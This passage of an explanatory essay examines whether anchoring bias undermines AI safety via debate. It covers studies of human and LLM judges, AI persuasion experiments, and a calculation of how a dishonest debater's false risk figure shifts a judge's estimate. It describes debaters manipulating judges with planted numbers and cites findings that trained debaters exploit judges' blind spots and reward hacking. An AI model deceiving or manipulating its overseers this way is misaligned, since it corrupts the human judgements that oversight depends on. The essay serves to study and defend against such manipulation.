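Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In the original proposal, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. With human judges, the length of the debate and what the judge could see seem to have mattered. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns about a short story had not significantly helped judges. In its own debates, judges could ask questions and continue until they were ready to decide, but could not read the story. Debate improved accuracy under those conditions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the story from the judges and found that people judged better than models. *Training Language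 Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves.

All of these experiments asked the judge to choose an answer, not to estimate a quantity. They therefore show whether debate helps people pick the right answer, but not how a debater's misleading number would affect a judge's estimate.

### The closest test of an anchor in a debate

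No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of an irrelevant number put forward by a debater. The closest work, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tested anchoring with words. Models argued over who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as a needless second argument, a logical fallacy or impressive jargon. To test anchoring, the debater presented one interpretation of the evidence as the natural starting point and returned to it in its rebuttal.

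Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose the guilty suspect, with a small bonus for being right. Across all four tricks, choices moved 8.6 points towards the side using them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but its interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4, so chance could explain it. Only 74 people saw an anchoring debate, and an experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 9 points about two times in three.

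The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how well an average trick would work. It may be a better estimate of what would happen after training, since a debater rewarded for winning would also keep the tricks that worked.

Liu and colleagues found no sign that expertise helped the judges. People with more experience of debating or judging debates were no more accurate. Those who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent of those with little familiarity (p = 0.048). This result is borderline and one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Participants' familiarity with the particular trick made no difference to how often they fell for it. The most confident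 judges were right less than half the time. These findings fit the sentencing experiments, in which experienced lawyers were more confident but no less anchored. However, the expertise here was self-reported and mostly unrelated to the facts of the stories.

Noticing the trick seemed to help people resist it a little. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased. They were also no more accurate, because the researchers had given the tricks to the side telling the truth as often as to the other.

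Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the difference could be an effect of first impressions, or the stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

### How persuasive the debaters could be

Debate judges will face skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. AI models moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate study, AI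 raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought their partner had made things up (0.05).

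That is a bad sign for debate judges who have to spot a false figure by themselves. But the persuaders in these conversations had no opponent to correct them, and a change in political views is not an anchoring effect. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading matters little in a debate, because the judge decides straight away.

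### Anchors and AI judges

The judge in a debate may be a model, because human judges are slow and expensive. Most models that researchers have tested are influenced by anchors, though a model could in theory be immune. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the usual test, which copies the human experiments, including the comparative question.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested six models, from very small ones to GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most matched or exceeded the human anchoring index, which the paper gives as 0.4 to 0.6. Larger models resisted anchors better than small ones, and reasoning models resisted them best. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found anchoring in most tests of six open-source models, with large differences between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*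 (2026) cites work showing that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong and follow them when they are right but unsure, much as uncertain people do.

The most relevant study for debate tested models that grade written work. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models mark 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt added that the text was a revision and had previously scored some number below 4. The researchers picked that number at random, and the text was always the same. These are the differences from the marks that models gave without any history:

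| Model | Change in average mark | Cohen's d (size only) | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | 0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | 0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | 0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | 0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | 0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | 0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.02 | +4.2 |

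Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks fell the most, but three models whose marks varied less had a larger effect size (d). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

These results may not be ordinary anchoring. When GPT-4.1 marked a piece of creative writing, a previous score of 1 lowered its mark about as much as a previous score of 3.9, but with ordinary anchoring the lower score should have had a larger effect. The model may instead have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the text, which would be reasonable because the prompt presented the score as genuine. When it marked a summary, however, its mark rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the previous score, which is much like an anchoring index of 0.27.

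The effect also extended to choices. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort business messages, which people had already labelled, into three categories. When the prompt included a wrong label as the previous verdict, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. Unlike the percentages that the doctors saw, a suggested verdict is already one of the options, so it can affect the choice without first shifting a probability.

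### Will the opponent expose a bad number?

In AI debate, the opposing debater can point out that a number is false. Courts have a similar defence, and it works only partly. Judges in Ohio had ruled a damages award from a television show irrelevant, but a low award still reduced the damages they set. German defence lawyers moved their own demands towards the prosecutor's, and an AI opponent could do the same, since models also follow anchors.

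The weights from the manslaughter experiment (0.29 for the prosecutor's demand, 0.37 for the defence's and the remaining 0.34 for the student's own view) allow a rough calculation for the software example. Suppose that the dishonest debater claims a risk of 60 per cent, the honest one replies with the true figure of 20, and the debate judge would also have said 20 unaided. The estimate will be

0.29 × 60 + 0.37 × 20 + 0.34 × 20 = 31.6 per cent,

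which is still above the company's limit of 30. The honest debater would have to claim less than about 16 per cent to win. Even a claim of zero would leave the estimate at 24 per cent, so no reply could cancel the false number completely. If debates really worked like this, training would reward both sides for exaggerating.

The calculation pessimistically assumes that debate judges treat a refuted number like a prosecutor's demand. A defence lawyer can't show that a demand is false, because it is a proposal, but a debater can show that an opponent's figure has no basis, and the judge may then largely ignore it. AI debaters would also practise against each other thousands of times and get a decision after each debate, while a defence lawyer seldom learns what a different reply would have achieved.

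But training improves the dishonest debater as well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models through debate made them less likely to exploit flaws in how a judge scores their work. The paper still predicts that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrict them. It also found that models learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots much more easily than they learn to convince the judge of the right solution. In a debate about a number, the opponent could therefore persuade the judge that 60 per cent is wrong without conveying that the answer is 20. The judge would then have to adjust downwards from 60, as the participants did with the wheel of fortune.

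### Possible remedies

Debate judges could record an estimate before the debate begins. Carro and colleagues did this to measure how far opinions changed, but it could also give judges their own number to weigh against a debater's. If the judge in the software example started at 20 per cent and moved to 34, averaging the two would give 27, and the company would rightly release the software. But the first estimate may be bad. If the judge started at 50 per cent and an honest debate brought the estimate down to 20, the average would be 35 and the decision would be wrong. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right less than half the time before the debate, so giving weight to their first opinions would have lost much of what they learned.

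The first estimate might be better used to flag debates that need checking. If debate judges' estimates move a long way after a debater names a figure, the organisers could show the same debate to new judges with the figure removed. A large gap between the two groups' estimates would mean that the figure caused the shift, and the organisers could then check whether it had any support.

Another remedy is to make debaters show how they arrived at each number. This follows the prime-counting method, in which a claim is accepted only if its parts are. It should work well when the parts can be checked, such as a count of past failures, but will help much less when they are guesses. A debater could present 60 per cent as an 80 per cent chance of a fault times a 75 per cent chance that the fault is serious, when the true figures are 40 and 50 per cent. If each figure pulls the judge's estimate with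 an anchoring index of 0.36, the judge will estimate 54 and 59 per cent, which multiply to 32 per cent. That is hardly better than the 34 per cent from the bare claim, and the derivation may make the number look more credible.

Better evidence supports giving the debate judge comparison figures. Students who had just seen the populations of some African countries moved much less towards anchors, so a judge who knows how often similar software has failed should be harder to mislead. Example awards helped the Ohio judges less clearly, perhaps because the awards were few and varied widely. Someone other than the debaters should choose the comparisons, because auditors followed figures that management had selected. New technologies may have no similar cases to use as comparisons.

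Reference points can also make a model's marks more reliable. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this when it gave models an example of an answer that deserves full marks, and it recommends the practice. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing a model a marked example from the same category before it grades, a deliberate use of an informative anchor to set the model's scale.

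Telling a model to ignore a number has had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one summary, and the previous score lowered the mark by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. When the same model sorted business messages, however, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy. The researchers mainly advise leaving irrelevant information out of the prompt. This is easy with an old score but harder in a debate, where someone first has to decide which numbers are irrelevant.

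Limiting the length of debaters' statements could also help. The AI in the persuasion experiments lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. A debater with a small word limit has to choose its claims, and the opponent has time to answer each one. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, though they did this to hold people's attention, not to prevent manipulation. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, logic and replies separately before deciding, as some courts do with checklists. In their experiment, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others, but most of those who cited physical evidence had read the two easier stories.

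Nobody has tested whether any of these remedies works against a planted number in a debate. Such a test would need far fewer judges if it asked them for a probability instead of a choice. Researchers could take one debate, change a single unsupported figure from 20 to 60 per cent, and have the opponent ignore it, refute it or offer a figure of its own. With 100 debate judges in each group, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 points in the software example. If the judges only chose whether to release the software, researchers would need nearly 500 in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 59 per cent in the share who hold it back.
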